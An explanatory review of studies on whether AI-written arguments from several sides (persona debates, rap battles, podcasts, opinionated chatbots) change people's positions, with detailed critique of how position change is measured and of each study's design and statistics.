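# Whether AI-generated viewpoints change people's own positions, and what people say changed them

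## How a change of position is defined and measured

Someone unsure whether their city should charge drivers to enter the centre can ask a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, for the arguments on each side. The model might write that the charge would reduce traffic and raise money for buses, but that it would also cost shift workers money and hurt trade. Researchers have begun to study whether people's views change after reading both sides, how far and in which direction, and what people say caused the change.

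AI-written arguments reach people in several forms. A two-sided summary presents the cases for and against side by side. In a debate between personas, the model writes the parts of two or more characters, such as a nurse and an economist, who argue while the user reads. Two opposed advisers each defend a different answer, and the user has to choose one of the answers. A chatbot that disagrees argues for whichever side the user did not take. In free conversation, the user discusses the issue with the model.

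Multi-viewpoint exposure means that the user sees AI-written arguments from two or more sides of one question. Summaries, persona debates and paired advisers all count. A chatbot that disagrees with the user presents only one side, though the result may be much the same for someone who already knows the arguments for their own view. In a free conversation, the viewpoints the user sees depend on what they ask.

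### Four things that can change

A person's position, or stance, is where they place themselves for or against a stated proposal or claim, usually on a rating scale. Studies often conflate a change of position with three other effects of reading. Readers may learn new arguments, which a researcher can check with a quiz. They may understand their opponents better, and be able to explain an objection in words those opponents would accept. Their confidence may also change, so that they still support a proposal but are less sure about it. None of these requires a change of position. Someone can learn a great deal and keep the same position because the new arguments on the two sides balance, or because their position depends on a value that none of the arguments addressed.

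Confidence and position are the hardest pair to separate because many scales record both in one number. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) designed the measures in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* to address this problem. Their 304 participants rated statements on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI response that took one side, and rated the statements again. Participants could not choose 50, so everyone had to lean one way. Subtracting 50 from a rating gives a number whose sign shows which side the person is on and whose size shows how strongly they hold that position.

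A switch is then a change of sign, which means the person has crossed the midpoint. The second measure, which Wu and colleagues call a shift, is the distance moved, counted as positive toward the AI's side and negative away from it. It equals *a*(*x*₂ − *x*₁), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the first and second ratings, and *a* is +1 if the AI argued for the statement and −1 if it argued against it. Someone who drops from 90 to 60 on a statement the AI argued against has shifted by 30 points without switching.

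In 21.0 percent of responses, people switched to the AI's side. In another 28.7 percent, they already agreed with the AI and came to agree more strongly, and in 9.0 percent they stayed opposed but less firmly. Counting only switches leaves out the last two groups, which make up more than a third of all responses.

### Ratings, self-reports and reasons

Measured change is the difference between a person's ratings before and after exposure. Self-reported change is the person's answer when asked afterwards whether their view has changed. A reported reason is the cause they give for changing or keeping their view.

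*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports a study of 4,088 Americans who talked with chatbots. Participants rated a set of policy proposals before and after the conversation. They also answered a yes-or-no question about whether talking to the chatbot had changed their views on any of the proposals, and explained their answer in their own words.

That yes-or-no question requires two judgements at once, whether a view changed and whether the chatbot changed it. It also covers the whole set of proposals, while each rating covers one. A person could truthfully answer no after several ratings had moved by a point, or yes because a conversation had made them doubt their reasons without changing their ratings. People also often misremember where they stood a few minutes earlier. Self-reports and ratings are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

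### Net and gross change

Suppose 100 people rate the congestion charge on a 7-point scale, read arguments from both sides, and rate it again. Twenty move up one point, 20 move down one point, and 60 give the same rating. Each person's change, *d*, is their second rating minus their first.

- Net change is the average of *d*: (20 × 1 + 20 × (−1) + 60 × 0) / 100 = 0.
- Gross change, as the share of people who moved at all, is 40 / 100 = 40 percent.
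- Gross change, as the average size of movement whatever its direction, is (20 + 20) / 100 = 0.4 points. This is the mean absolute change.

From the same data, one researcher could report that the arguments had no effect on opinion and another that they moved two readers in five. No reader switched sides, because the midpoint of the scale is 4 and a one-point step can't take anyone from one side of it to the other.

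A group with a net change of zero can also have become more divided or less divided. If the 20 who moved up were already supporters and the 20 who moved down were already opponents, the two sides have moved further apart. If the supporters moved down and the opponents moved up, they have moved closer together. A study has to report where people started, or at least whether the spread of the ratings grew, for readers to distinguish these cases.

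Now suppose that 17 of the 100 would have moved a point, in roughly equal numbers each way, if they had read nothing and answered twice. This figure is realistic, since in one experiment with free conversation, 17.4 percent of the participants who never discussed the issue moved. Subtracting the 17 leaves 23 percentage points of gross change and 0.23 points of mean absolute change, while net change is still about zero.

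The data are consistent with the arguments having moved anywhere from 23 to 40 people. The number is 23 if all 17 people who would have moved without the arguments also moved after reading them. It is 40 if reading the arguments kept all 17 from moving, so that the 40 who moved are different people. The 23 is also an estimate. With 100 people in each group, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 35 percentage points, and with 20 people in each group it would extend below zero.

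### Why a before-and-after difference is not yet an effect

People's answers can change even when they have read nothing, mostly because people answer survey questions unreliably. Suppose nobody's view changes, but one answer in ten is a slip, half of them a point too high and half a point too low. Two independent answers from the same person will then differ for 18.5 percent of people. Slips in opposite directions cancel out in the group's net change, but they all add to gross change. A study that reports the share of people who moved, without an estimate of how many would have moved anyway, therefore gives an inflated figure that can't be corrected.

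A finer scale makes this worse. Wu and colleagues used a slider with 100 usable positions, and 77.9 percent of responses showed some movement, a figure that is hard to compare with a share from a 7-point scale. In 19.3 percent of responses, people moved away from the side the AI had taken. Some of them had misread which side that was, and the figure falls to 12.2 percent when based on the side people thought the AI had taken. Because every participant saw AI responses, the study cannot show how much of the remaining movement away is scatter. But if careless answers fall evenly in both directions, some of the movement toward the AI is scatter too.

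Random error can also make people look open-minded when their views haven't changed. Some people who give an extreme answer have overstated their usual view, and they tend to answer closer to the average the next time, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose the group's average is 4 both times, the two ratings are equally spread and linearly related, and they correlate at 0.8 with no exposure in between. A person who first answered *x* will then answer 4 + 0.8(*x* − 4) on average, so those who began at 7 will average 6.4 and those who began at 1 will average 1.6. A researcher who recruited only people who answered 1 or 7 and showed them both sides would see each group move 0.6 points toward the middle on average, even if the arguments had no effect.

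A control group addresses both problems. Its participants answer the same questions at the same interval but don't see the viewpoints being tested. If the researcher assigns people to the groups at random, slips and regression to the mean should affect both groups equally, and the difference between the groups is the effect of the exposure.

What the control group does can also affect the measured change. Hewitt and colleagues had a quarter of their participants chat with the same models about travel. Half of the study's topics concerned rules for chatbots, and using a chatbot might have shifted opinions on those rules whatever the conversation was about. With an idle control group, the study could not have ruled out that possibility.

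### What a repeated question does to the answer

Asking people to rate their position before the exposure may change the rating they give afterwards. The first question can draw their attention to considerations they would have ignored, or they may stick to their first answer to look consistent. For these reasons, political scientists have mostly asked only once, after the exposure, and compared groups.

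Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs in six studies to test whether asking people for their position both before and after treatment changes the results. These repeated-measures designs tended to yield the same results as the usual designs, which ask only afterwards, and were much more precise. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a researcher who asks only afterwards needs about 1,000 people, while one who asks twice needs between 200 and 600, depending on how closely the two answers correlate.

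A larger test gave less reassuring results. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six well-known experiments on each of three samples, with 13,163 American adults in all. They randomly chose which experiments each person would take in the repeated form, giving their view both before and after. In one experiment, some people learned that foreign aid takes about 1 percent of the federal budget. In the sample drawn from a randomly recruited panel, this raised support for aid by 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1 among people who gave their view only afterwards, and by 0.065 among those who had also given it beforehand.

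The repeated form produced smaller effects in 16 of the 18 comparisons. On average it shrank effects by 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 11.5 to 28.5 percent. In the before-and-after experiments, which are the closest to studies of AI-written arguments, the shrinkage was 21 percent.

However, repeated measurement also cut the standard error roughly in half, as quadrupling the sample would. Jordan and colleagues therefore still recommend it for most purposes, and so does the later version of their article, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*. That is surely right for a study of a hundred people, but in a study of many thousands, shrinking the measured effect by a fifth can be a larger error than the imprecision that repetition removes.

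The most likely cause is pressure to be consistent. Nearly all of the shrinkage occurred among people who judged correctly whether their answer had changed, and presumably remembered the first one. Jordan and colleagues caution that this comparison is not randomized, because people made the judgement after the exposure. Putting more questions between the two ratings did not reduce the shrinkage and, if anything, increased it very slightly.

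A control group removes any effect that repeating the question has on everyone, but not people's tendency to resist the arguments because they have already committed to an answer. If the 20 percent figure is accurate, a net change of 0.4 points in a before-and-after study would have been 0.5 had nobody answered beforehand. It is uncertain whether the figure applies to AI-written arguments. The six experiments used a sentence or two of information or a change of wording, whereas ten minutes of argument might overcome people's wish to be consistent, or might give them more time to become more committed to their first answer.

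Studies that compare formats often show each person both, such as a plain summary and then a persona debate, with half the participants seeing them in the reverse order. The first format can then affect the response to the second, which is called carryover. Liu and Zhang (2026) calculate the resulting bias in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*. Let τ be the true difference between the formats, and let δ be the carryover from seeing the summary first minus the carryover from seeing the debate first. Averaging over both rounds gives τ + δ/2, so carryover causes no bias if it is the same in both orders. But if the debate actually moves people 0.3 points more than the summary, and δ is 0.2, the study will report 0.4, regardless of sample size.

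Researchers commonly test for unequal carryover and pool the rounds if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that the test is too weak to justify this, because it will usually miss a difference in carryover large enough to matter. They prefer that researchers report how large the difference would need to be to overturn the result. In the eight papers where they calculated this, the estimated difference averaged about a third of the pooled effect, but it would have had to be somewhat larger than the effect to make the finding statistically insignificant. Unequal carryover is therefore more likely to distort the size of such results than to change their direction, which is usually safe.

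### Guessing what the researcher wants

Participants may also guess what a study is for and give the answers they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. Random assignment gives little protection against this, because someone who has just read arguments about a congestion charge and is then asked the same question about it again has a clue to the study's purpose that the control group lacks.

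In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tried to produce demand effects. They repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and gave a random subset either a hint about the study's purpose or the hypothesis itself. In one variant, they gave different groups opposite accounts of the result the researchers expected. On average, this information did not change the experiments' results. Even when they paid respondents to answer as the researchers hoped, they found differences in only some of the experiments, and none when they pooled them all.

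One explanation for the absence of demand effects in survey experiments is that people give their own opinion whatever the researcher would like. Another, discussed in a 2019 blog post, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention*, is that respondents barely take in what they read. If the second is right, the absence of demand effects is least reassuring for studies that hold people's attention, such as those with a long conversation.

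de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, put a number on the problem. They deliberately signalled their aims to participants in 11 standard tasks from economics, and obtained bounds that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. They call typical demand effects "probably modest", and next to a large effect they are. But if ratings on a 7-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, then 0.13 of that is 0.2 points, and a net change of 0.2 points would be a respectable finding in a study of opinion.

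With two-sided material, it is also less clear how a participant could help the researcher, because a balanced summary doesn't show which side the researcher favours. Participants may well guess that the researcher hopes they will be open-minded, and those who want to help could move toward the middle of the scale or answer yes when asked whether the arguments had changed their view. Mummolo and Peterson tested hypotheses about the effects of particular treatments, so their result is only weak evidence about whether participants try to seem open-minded.

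## Small user studies of systems that lay out several viewpoints

Researchers who build a system for showing people several viewpoints usually try it first on a handful of students. These trials are useful for learning what people notice and where the system confuses them, but much worse for measuring whether it changed anyone's position, because they seldom have a control group and have too few participants to give a reliable percentage. One trial nevertheless reported that students changed their position in more than half of cases after watching a 90-second AI-written debate.

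### Changes of position after a 90-second debate

In *Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues*, Mibayashi, Urakawa and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to write a debate in the form of a rap battle for each of 40 topics from Japan's national school debating championships. Two rappers took opposite sides and answered each other in rhyme, with two eight-line verses each, and a speech synthesiser performed the result. On whether Japan should charge for ambulances, one rapper argued that a fee would deter needless calls and make way for serious cases. The other replied that the poor would suffer, and asked who has the right to decide which calls are needless.

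Six students took part. Three watched 20 of the debates and the other three watched the remaining 20. Before and after each debate, they chose one of six answers: agree, somewhat agree, neutral, somewhat disagree, disagree or undecided. The second answer differed from the first in 63 of the 120 pairs (52.5 percent).

In 21 of those 63 cases, the student had answered "undecided" before the debate and so had no position to change. Every "undecided" answer changed, 19 to a side and 2 to neutral. Because "undecided" isn't a point on the scale, these changes have no distance or direction. They suggest that a short debate can help people form a first opinion, which is different from persuading someone who already had one. Without the undecided cases, 42 of 99 answers (42 percent) changed.

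Mibayashi and colleagues describe the movement as mild. Students seldom jumped from one end of the scale to the other, and 38 times they kept the "disagree" or "somewhat disagree" they had started with. The paper concludes that students tended to refine or moderate their views. However, the four transitions it gives as examples fit that description badly:

- 11 moves from neutral to somewhat disagree
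- 9 from undecided to disagree
- 7 from neutral to somewhat agree
- 7 from somewhat disagree to somewhat agree

In 27 of these 34 cases, an undecided student took a side, and in nine of those the student went straight to full disagreement. In the other seven, the student moved from somewhat disagree to somewhat agree. None of the 34 was a move toward the middle. The seven count as switches because they crossed the midpoint, although each covered only two steps, so switches make up at least a sixth of the 42 changes.

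Without a control group, nobody can tell how many of the 42 answers would have changed anyway. The 52.5 percent also counts changes in both directions, and Mibayashi and colleagues don't calculate the net change, so it is unclear whether the debates moved the students toward the proposals or away from them on average.

The percentage is less precise than 120 answers would suggest, because the answers come from only six people. If some people change their answers readily and others hardly ever do, 20 answers from one person carry less information than one answer from each of 20 people. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per person and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike one person's answers are. With *m* = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the 120 answers are equivalent to about 41 independent ones, and the 95 percent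 confidence interval runs from 37 to 68 percent. With ρ = 0.3, they are equivalent to about 18, and the interval runs from 29 to 76 percent. Even these figures overstate the precision, since six people are too few to estimate ρ. Adding debates per person would hardly help, so a more precise estimate would require more people.

The order of the verses may have mattered too. The model's instructions fixed the order, so the second rapper always spoke last. In the ambulance debate, that rapper opposed the fee. If the opponent usually spoke last, the order rather than the arguments could explain some of the shift toward disagreement. Showing half the viewers the reverse order would have tested this.

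After each debate, students also rated on a five-point scale whether it had made them reconsider their opinion. The average was 3.09, barely above the middle. Mibayashi and colleagues call this consistent with the 52.5 percent rate of position change. If students had answered 4 whenever their position changed and 2 whenever it didn't, the average would have been 3.05. But it would have been 3 if they had chosen the middle option every time, whether or not their position changed. The paper gives only the average, so readers can't compare the two answers case by case to distinguish these possibilities.

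### New arguments

Before each debate, the students listed the opinions or discussion points they could think of, 254 in all. Afterwards, they listed 247 new ones they had learned from the debate. Both totals average about two per topic. Mibayashi and colleagues conclude that the debates nearly doubled the number of points students could identify.

The students did a different task for each list, though, since they had to think of points unaided for the first and only repeat what they had just heard for the second. They also judged for themselves which points were new, and might have thought of some of them if they'd had another minute. The 247 points are good evidence that students could follow the rhymed arguments, but weaker evidence that they learned twice as much as they already knew. They don't show what students remembered a week later.

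The proportional gain in arguments was largest among students who said they knew least. Where students rated their familiarity with a topic as very low, their total after the debate was 3.32 times the number they had listed beforehand. Much of this may be because they started with shorter lists. Two new arguments triple a list of one but lengthen a list of six by only a third, so the ratio would be highest for unfamiliar topics even if every student took two new arguments from every debate. Mibayashi and colleagues don't report whether students also changed their position more often on topics they knew less about.

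*What Makes an Initial Reaction Ready for Discussion?* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at which AI contributions people find useful. Its prototype, StanceLab, helps someone work out an opinion before posting it online. Three personas reply to every message at once. The Interviewer asks a clarifying question, the Mentor suggests how to organise the argument, and the Opponent raises an objection. Six members of a student developer community each had one session with the personas and one with an ordinary chatbot, on different questions, one of which was whether their community should keep growing or shrink to rebuild personal ties.

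Participants valued a question or objection that exposed something they had missed. One singled out the question of whether the community's problem was really its headcount or something more specific. The Opponent was the riskiest of the three personas, because it sometimes used weak analogies or attacked a point the participant had already abandoned. Three participants found it tiring to deal with separate replies. When the topic was personal, one participant felt "publicly judged", as if three strangers had answered a Facebook post.

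Six people are enough to discover problems like these, since a difficulty that affects three users in ten has an 88 percent chance of turning up at least once among six. But six is far too few to show how common a difficulty is. If three of the six report it, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of users affected runs from 12 to 88 percent. Hong and colleagues appropriately use their results to plan the next prototype and leave general claims to controlled studies. Mibayashi and colleagues also had six participants, but they claim too much when they write that their findings demonstrate the effectiveness of the debates.

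Groups can also use arguments from AI personas in their work. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried their tool in an assembly of 19 students drafting recommendations for a more sustainable campus. The students had volunteered, so they were already keen on the subject, and the assembly included no university staff or local residents. The tool transcribed each small group's discussion, and OpenAI's GPT-4o then created three fictional people whom the policies would affect, including at least one with little interest in sustainability. Students read a short biography of each, picked one, and read what that person disagreed with and what, in that person's view, the group had overlooked.

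The personas were often owners of small local businesses worried about costs. Several groups then added questions about those costs to their list for a panel of experts, in words close to the model's suggestions. But the students rejected most of the model's questions and complained that many were too general or repeated their own. One student feared that assemblies would use such personas as a poor substitute for inviting the missing people.

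### Empathy and respect for opponents

Fulay and Roy surveyed the students before the assembly and shortly after the session with the tool. Average empathy for people with different views on sustainability rose from 5.47 to 6.11, and for people who outright disagreed with the student it rose from 4.84 to 5.53. Students' ratings of their own ability to hear, understand and respect arguments against their beliefs also rose, from 5.37 to 6.00.

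None of these is a change of position. One student said that a persona called Tony cared about climate change but couldn't afford to act on it, which shows that the student understood Tony's objection but gives no sign that they accepted it. Fulay and Roy didn't ask students for their positions on particular policies before and after, so the study can't show whether empathy changed those positions. The closest measure was agreement with the statement that people who don't prioritise sustainability are actively harming society, which fell on average from 5.32 to 4.89. That is a change of position, but on a claim about opponents rather than on what the university should do.

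It isn't clear that the tool caused any of these changes. The students had spent the day in other discussions, and their comments credited each other as well as the personas. Fulay and Roy therefore decline to attribute the changes to the tool alone and propose a randomised experiment.

In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) asked 44 students to draft policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should prefer domestic job applicants. An AI interviewer had already recorded the views of 90 people on these subjects, and a language model predicted how strongly each of them would support a student's draft. Some students, chosen at random, could click on an interviewee and hear a recording of that person's reasons. The others saw only the distribution of predicted support.

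Students who could hear the reasons reported more perspective-taking than those who couldn't, and their drafts acknowledged differing views more fully. Both groups had drafted policies and watched the predicted support change, so these activities can't explain the difference. It probably came from the recordings, or from the faces and biographies that accompanied them. The study had only 44 participants, but it supports a kind of conclusion that the assembly couldn't. However, the students were competing for a $50 bonus for the most popular proposals, so their drafts reflect what they thought others would accept and don't show whether their own positions had changed.

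### Revised reasons and changed confidence

People may also keep their position but change their reasons for it, which would not show up on a rating scale. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, using a system that sets out the choices behind an answer. The idea comes from statistics, where researchers sometimes repeat an analysis with every defensible combination of choices to see how much the result depends on them.

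Suppose a user asks whether we should fear death. The system first offers ways to approach the question. One starts from what death takes from the person who dies, and another from what it is like to live knowing that one will die. Each option states what the user accepts by choosing it, for example that the answer depends on whether death deprives us of something valuable. Choosing that option leads to a further question, such as what exactly we lose, and so on until the user reaches an answer. One path might lead to the answer that we should fear death because it deprives us of the life we might have had, and another to the answer that death gives life its urgency and that people who fear it misunderstand it. The user can go back, change one choice and see which answers are still possible, or start from an answer and trace the choices that led to it.

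Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the tree with guidance from an expert in the field. Automated checks look for steps vague enough to lead to different results and for missing reasonable options. Philosophy trees have an average of 60 decisions and 140 answers. Each tree still reflects the model's training and the expert's tradition, and Ye and colleagues warn that some viewpoints may never appear as branches.

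Fifteen students tried the system, five each on philosophy, AI alignment and poetry. The poetry students had no proposition to take a position on. Each philosophy student chose a question, discussed it with ChatGPT for up to 20 minutes and wrote a short essay. The student then explored the tree and revised the essay while looking at the first draft.

| Question | Change in the revised essay |
|---|---|
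| Is being happy different from thinking you are? | Same conclusion, with open questions added at the end |
| If someone could predict all your choices, are you still choosing? | Same conclusion, but a genuine choice now requires deliberation |
| Without struggle, what is left to admire in a person? | Struggle goes from one factor among many to something that shapes admiration |
| Should we fear death? | Same conclusion, with an almost entirely new argument |
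| Is being identical different from being indistinguishable? | Conclusion reversed, from yes to no |

All five essays changed, but only one reversed its conclusion. That reversal is weaker evidence of persuasion by new arguments than it first appears, because the student's first draft had already described, and tried to rebut, the objection that good enough tests could tell any two distinct things apart. The student accepted this objection in the second draft, and may have seen why the rebuttal failed from the tree or simply from rereading the first draft.

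The design can't separate these explanations. Students always used ChatGPT first and the tree second, so they had already done some thinking by the time they used the tree. The researchers had also asked for a revision, and most people asked to revise an essay will change something. If some students had spent the second session with ChatGPT, or alone with their draft, their revisions would have shown how much the tree added. Ye and colleagues say they set out to study how people think with the whole system, not what each part contributes.

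The interviews better explain why the students found one format more useful than the other. Several said that ChatGPT mostly repeated their own ideas or listed what famous philosophers thought. One said that using it first had "reinforced prior assumptions". The students could see in the tree where two arguments diverged, and one realised that people who disagree about fearing death are often answering different questions.

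After talking to ChatGPT, that student had said, "I'm very set in my ways." After using the tree, the student still held that we should fear death but argued for it differently. The student who wrote about predicted choices expected more objections to the revised essay than to the first but said, "I would still stand by it." The student who had reversed their answer also felt confident after considering so many possibilities, so the students' confidence did not indicate whether their positions had changed.

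The alignment students judged how an AI assistant should respond to a contentious request. They ranked four ready-made responses and described an ideal one. They then marked paths through a tree as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable, and a researcher read their description back to them and asked whether they still agreed with it. One student had wanted the assistant to refuse to polish an essay that called European colonisation a blessing for indigenous people. While exploring the tree, the student considered an exception for class exercises, then rejected it because people would learn to use that excuse. The student still favoured refusal, now partly for a different reason, and their confidence rose slightly, from 6 or 7 out of 10 to 7 or 8.

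Confidence rose for three of the five alignment students and fell for two. One of the two, who had considered how an assistant should answer whether homosexuality is a sin, said "more clarity makes me less confident". In StanceLab, confidence in the opinion rose in seven of the nine sessions with a final rating and fell in none, with an average gain of 16.8 points out of 100. The average combines sessions with the three personas and sessions with the ordinary chatbot, so the gain can't be attributed to seeing several viewpoints. The StanceLab participants had also just written out their opinion for others to read, which may make people surer of it, whereas the alignment students had spent half an hour looking at ways an answer could go wrong.

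## Experiments that compare ways of presenting both sides

A trial of a single system can't show whether a plainer presentation of the same arguments would have changed people's positions just as much. Researchers have to compare two presentations, either by showing both to the same people or by randomly assigning each person to one. These experiments have found little evidence that the format matters, and better evidence that people change their positions when most of what they read opposes their own view.

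### A persona debate or a list of arguments

In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared a persona debate with a search tool. Their 40 participants, mostly college students, explored eight topics in a laboratory, four with each tool. The topics included whether humans should colonise space, whether abortion should be legal and whether schools should ban TikTok.

For the debate, OpenAI's GPT-4 generated a set of characters for each topic, each with a profession and a background but no stated position. Participants chose which characters took part and could rewrite or replace them. In each round, each character made one argument of up to 200 words in reply to the earlier ones. Participants could ask for further rounds, with the same characters or new ones. The search tool, ArgumentSearch, found web articles and listed snippets from them in two columns, for and against.

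Each tool offered both sides, so the experiment tests the debate format rather than exposure to multiple viewpoints. Participants stated their position and their confidence in it before and after each topic, and an eye-tracker recorded which arguments they read. Shi and colleagues expected the debate to draw people's eyes to opposing arguments and to move them further from their initial positions, but it did neither.

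### A score that multiplies movement by confidence

Shi and colleagues measured movement away from a person's starting side and weighted it by confidence. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the positions before and after, from 1 (very opposed) to 5 (very supportive), and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the confidence ratings, also from 1 to 5. The belief-change score is then:

- (*s*₁ − *s*₂) × (*c*₁ + *c*₂)/2 for someone who starts as a supporter
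- (*s*₂ − *s*₁) × (*c*₁ + *c*₂)/2 for someone who starts as an opponent

A positive score means the person moved away from their starting side, and a negative score means they became a firmer supporter or opponent.

Someone who starts out somewhat supporting a ban on TikTok in schools (4) with a confidence of 4, and ends up neutral (3) with a confidence of 2, scores (4 − 3) × (4 + 2)/2 = 3. If their confidence had stayed at 4, they would have scored 4. The person who lost confidence therefore gets a lower change score, although the arguments arguably affected them more. Someone who keeps their position scores zero, even if their confidence falls from 5 to 1.

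The score also leaves out people who start neutral, since they have no side to move away from. That is reasonable for a study of bias toward existing beliefs, but it omits people who form a first opinion, and they made up a large part of the movement in the Japanese study of rap debates.

The mean score was 0.40 for the debate and 0.47 for the search tool, and the median was zero for both. If average confidence was around 3, a one-step move scores about 3 points, so a mean of 0.40 equals about one net step away from the starting side for every seven or eight topics.

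Even this small movement may come from careless mistakes in answering rather than real changes of belief. Someone who starts at "very supportive" can only stay there or move away, so mistakes push the average above zero. The problem could be worse if the study used the questionnaire in the paper's appendix, which offers only three answers (supportive, neutral or undecided, and opposed), instead of the five-point scale described in the method section. With three answers, everyone with a position starts at one end, so no score can be negative and every mistake counts as a change of belief. The study had no comparison group that read nothing, so it can't show how much of the 0.40 and 0.47 came from mistakes.

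The difference between the tools was far from significant, but this doesn't establish that they were equally effective. The reported test implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.56 to 0.42 for the debate's advantage over the search tool, so the debate could have been better or worse by about as much as people moved on average.

Shi and colleagues did find a clear difference between the tools when they ignored people's starting sides and looked only at whether ratings rose or fell (p = 0.0015), though they don't report its direction. Perhaps GPT-4's characters leaned toward one answer more than the snippets did. That would push some people away from their starting side and others further into it, and the two effects would largely cancel out in the belief-change score. The experiment would then have compared different arguments as well as different formats.

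Each person used both tools, so unequal carryover could have biased the comparison. Shi and colleagues tested for it and found no evidence of it (p = 0.21), but tests of this kind have low statistical power.

### Choosing whom to hear

Shi and colleagues suggest that the debate did no better because participants were free to avoid opponents and did so. On average, people picked 0.91 fewer characters who disagreed with them than characters who agreed. Those who picked a larger share of opponents tended to move further from their starting side (a correlation of 0.38). The search tool showed both columns regardless of what participants preferred.

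The eye-tracking measure partly hides this avoidance. In both tools, people appeared to give slightly more than half of their attention to the opposing side (54 percent with the search tool and 52 percent with the debate). But Shi and colleagues calculated attention per character. Someone who reads three allies and one opponent for a minute each scores 50 percent, despite spending three quarters of the time on their own side.

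They also dropped the topics on which someone had read only one side, because the search tool always showed both. In those cases the debate had failed completely as a way of presenting several viewpoints, so the comparison describes only people who used the tool at least partly as intended. It covers 225 of the 312 topic sessions, after also excluding those where people started out neutral.

The correlation of 0.38 doesn't show that hearing more opponents changed people's minds. People who are open to changing their minds may seek out opponents and also move more, whatever they read. A few participants told the interviewers that they had looked for opponents on purpose. The change of mind could also have come first. Participants could swap characters between rounds, so someone persuaded in the first round might then have chosen more characters from their new side, and the study would have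 counted these as opponents.

The reading times give another reason to doubt that the opponents' arguments caused the change. If they did, people who read them for longer should have moved further. People tended to do so with the search tool, but in the debate the estimated relationship was slightly negative, and neither pattern was statistically significant. An experiment that randomly set the number of opponents each person heard could show whether the arguments caused the change.

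The paper's abstract gives more weight to a "buffering effect". People with a strong general tendency to favour confirming information paid less attention to opposing arguments, but this pattern looked weaker in the debate. The evidence is thin, with p-values of 0.085 for reading time and 0.15 for the number of times people's eyes rested on the text. This result and the paper's finding that topic familiarity made no reliable difference both concern attention rather than changes in people's positions.

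### The medium and the slant

*How do AI-generated Podcasts Influence the Opinions of Users on Debated Topics?* (Wang, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared formats on a larger scale. The 324 American participants saw a page of search results, read an AI summary or listened to an AI podcast with two synthetic hosts. Wang used Google's NotebookLM to make the summaries and podcasts from the same sources as the search pages. Each participant covered two topics, one moderately controversial (such as whether obesity is a disease) and one highly controversial (such as abortion).

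The material also came in supporting, opposing and neutral versions. The neutral version, which about a third of the participants received, balanced the two sides. For the podcasts, for example, Wang told NotebookLM to balance the sources that held each view. The slanted search pages also listed both sides but put all the results for one side first. For the slanted summaries and podcasts, Wang told NotebookLM to focus on one side's sources.

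People moved in the direction of the slant in all three formats, and the slant explained about 6 percent of the variation in how they moved. Since Wang assigned the slants at random, careless answers and regression to the mean can't account for this.

The format made no significant difference (p = 0.52), but the test could hardly have detected one. Wang measured change as the second rating minus the first, so opposite shifts cancel out in the average. If a supporting podcast raised ratings by one point and an opposing podcast lowered them by one point, while slanted search pages moved them by only 0.2 points each way, the average change would be zero for both formats, even though the podcast had five times as large an effect.

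Wang also ran a better test, which checked whether the slant's effect depended on the format, and again found no significant difference (p = 0.69). This is surprising because people spent far longer with the podcast (602 seconds on average) than with the summary (67 seconds) or the search page (43 seconds). However, with about 64 answers for each combination of format and slant, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

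Individual ratings changed more often after podcasts. 56 percent moved at least one point on the 7-point scale, compared with 47 percent for the search pages and 46 percent for the summaries. Among people who received balanced material, the podcast listeners' changes were also more spread out. Balanced podcasts may therefore move more individuals without moving the average. But their listeners gave their second rating about ten minutes after the first, while people who saw a search page did so within a minute or so, and the listeners may have remembered their first answer less well. Nobody rated the topics twice without seeing any material, so it is impossible to tell how much the delay contributed.

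Wang also found a correlation of −0.36 between people's first rating and how much their rating changed, so higher first ratings tended to fall more. Regression to the mean could produce almost all of this. If two sets of ratings have the same spread and correlate at *r*, the correlation between the first rating and the change is −√((1 − *r*)/2), even when nobody has been persuaded. With *r* = 0.8, that is −0.32.

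### A balanced chatbot against one that disagrees

Wang's slants did not depend on what the reader already believed, so both supporters and opponents could get a supporting podcast. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead set the slant relative to each participant's own view in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*. They randomly assigned each of 83 students one of three chatbots, all running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to discuss whether economic growth helps environmental protection.

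The balanced chatbot answered each message with one argument for the student's view and one against it. The opposing chatbot always disagreed and gave an argument against the student's view, while the reinforcing chatbot always agreed and gave an argument for it. Students exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with a chatbot, then discussed the same topic with a person.

| Chatbot | Students | Changed position | Trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) |
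|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 9 (31%) | 5.49 |
| Opposing | 27 | 16 (59%) | 4.56 |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 9 (33%) | 5.17 |

The paper is inconsistent about when these changes happened. The introduction and discussion place them in the later conversation with a person. According to the method section, though, coders compared the positions each student stated before and after using the chatbot, and the results come from the chatbot logs. The method section is the better guide because it describes what the coders did.

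The percentages would mean little if the coding had come after the second conversation, because that conversation ended only when the student and the other person reached a consensus. The other person was a research assistant following a script, who disagreed with every student for about ten minutes while gradually working toward agreement.

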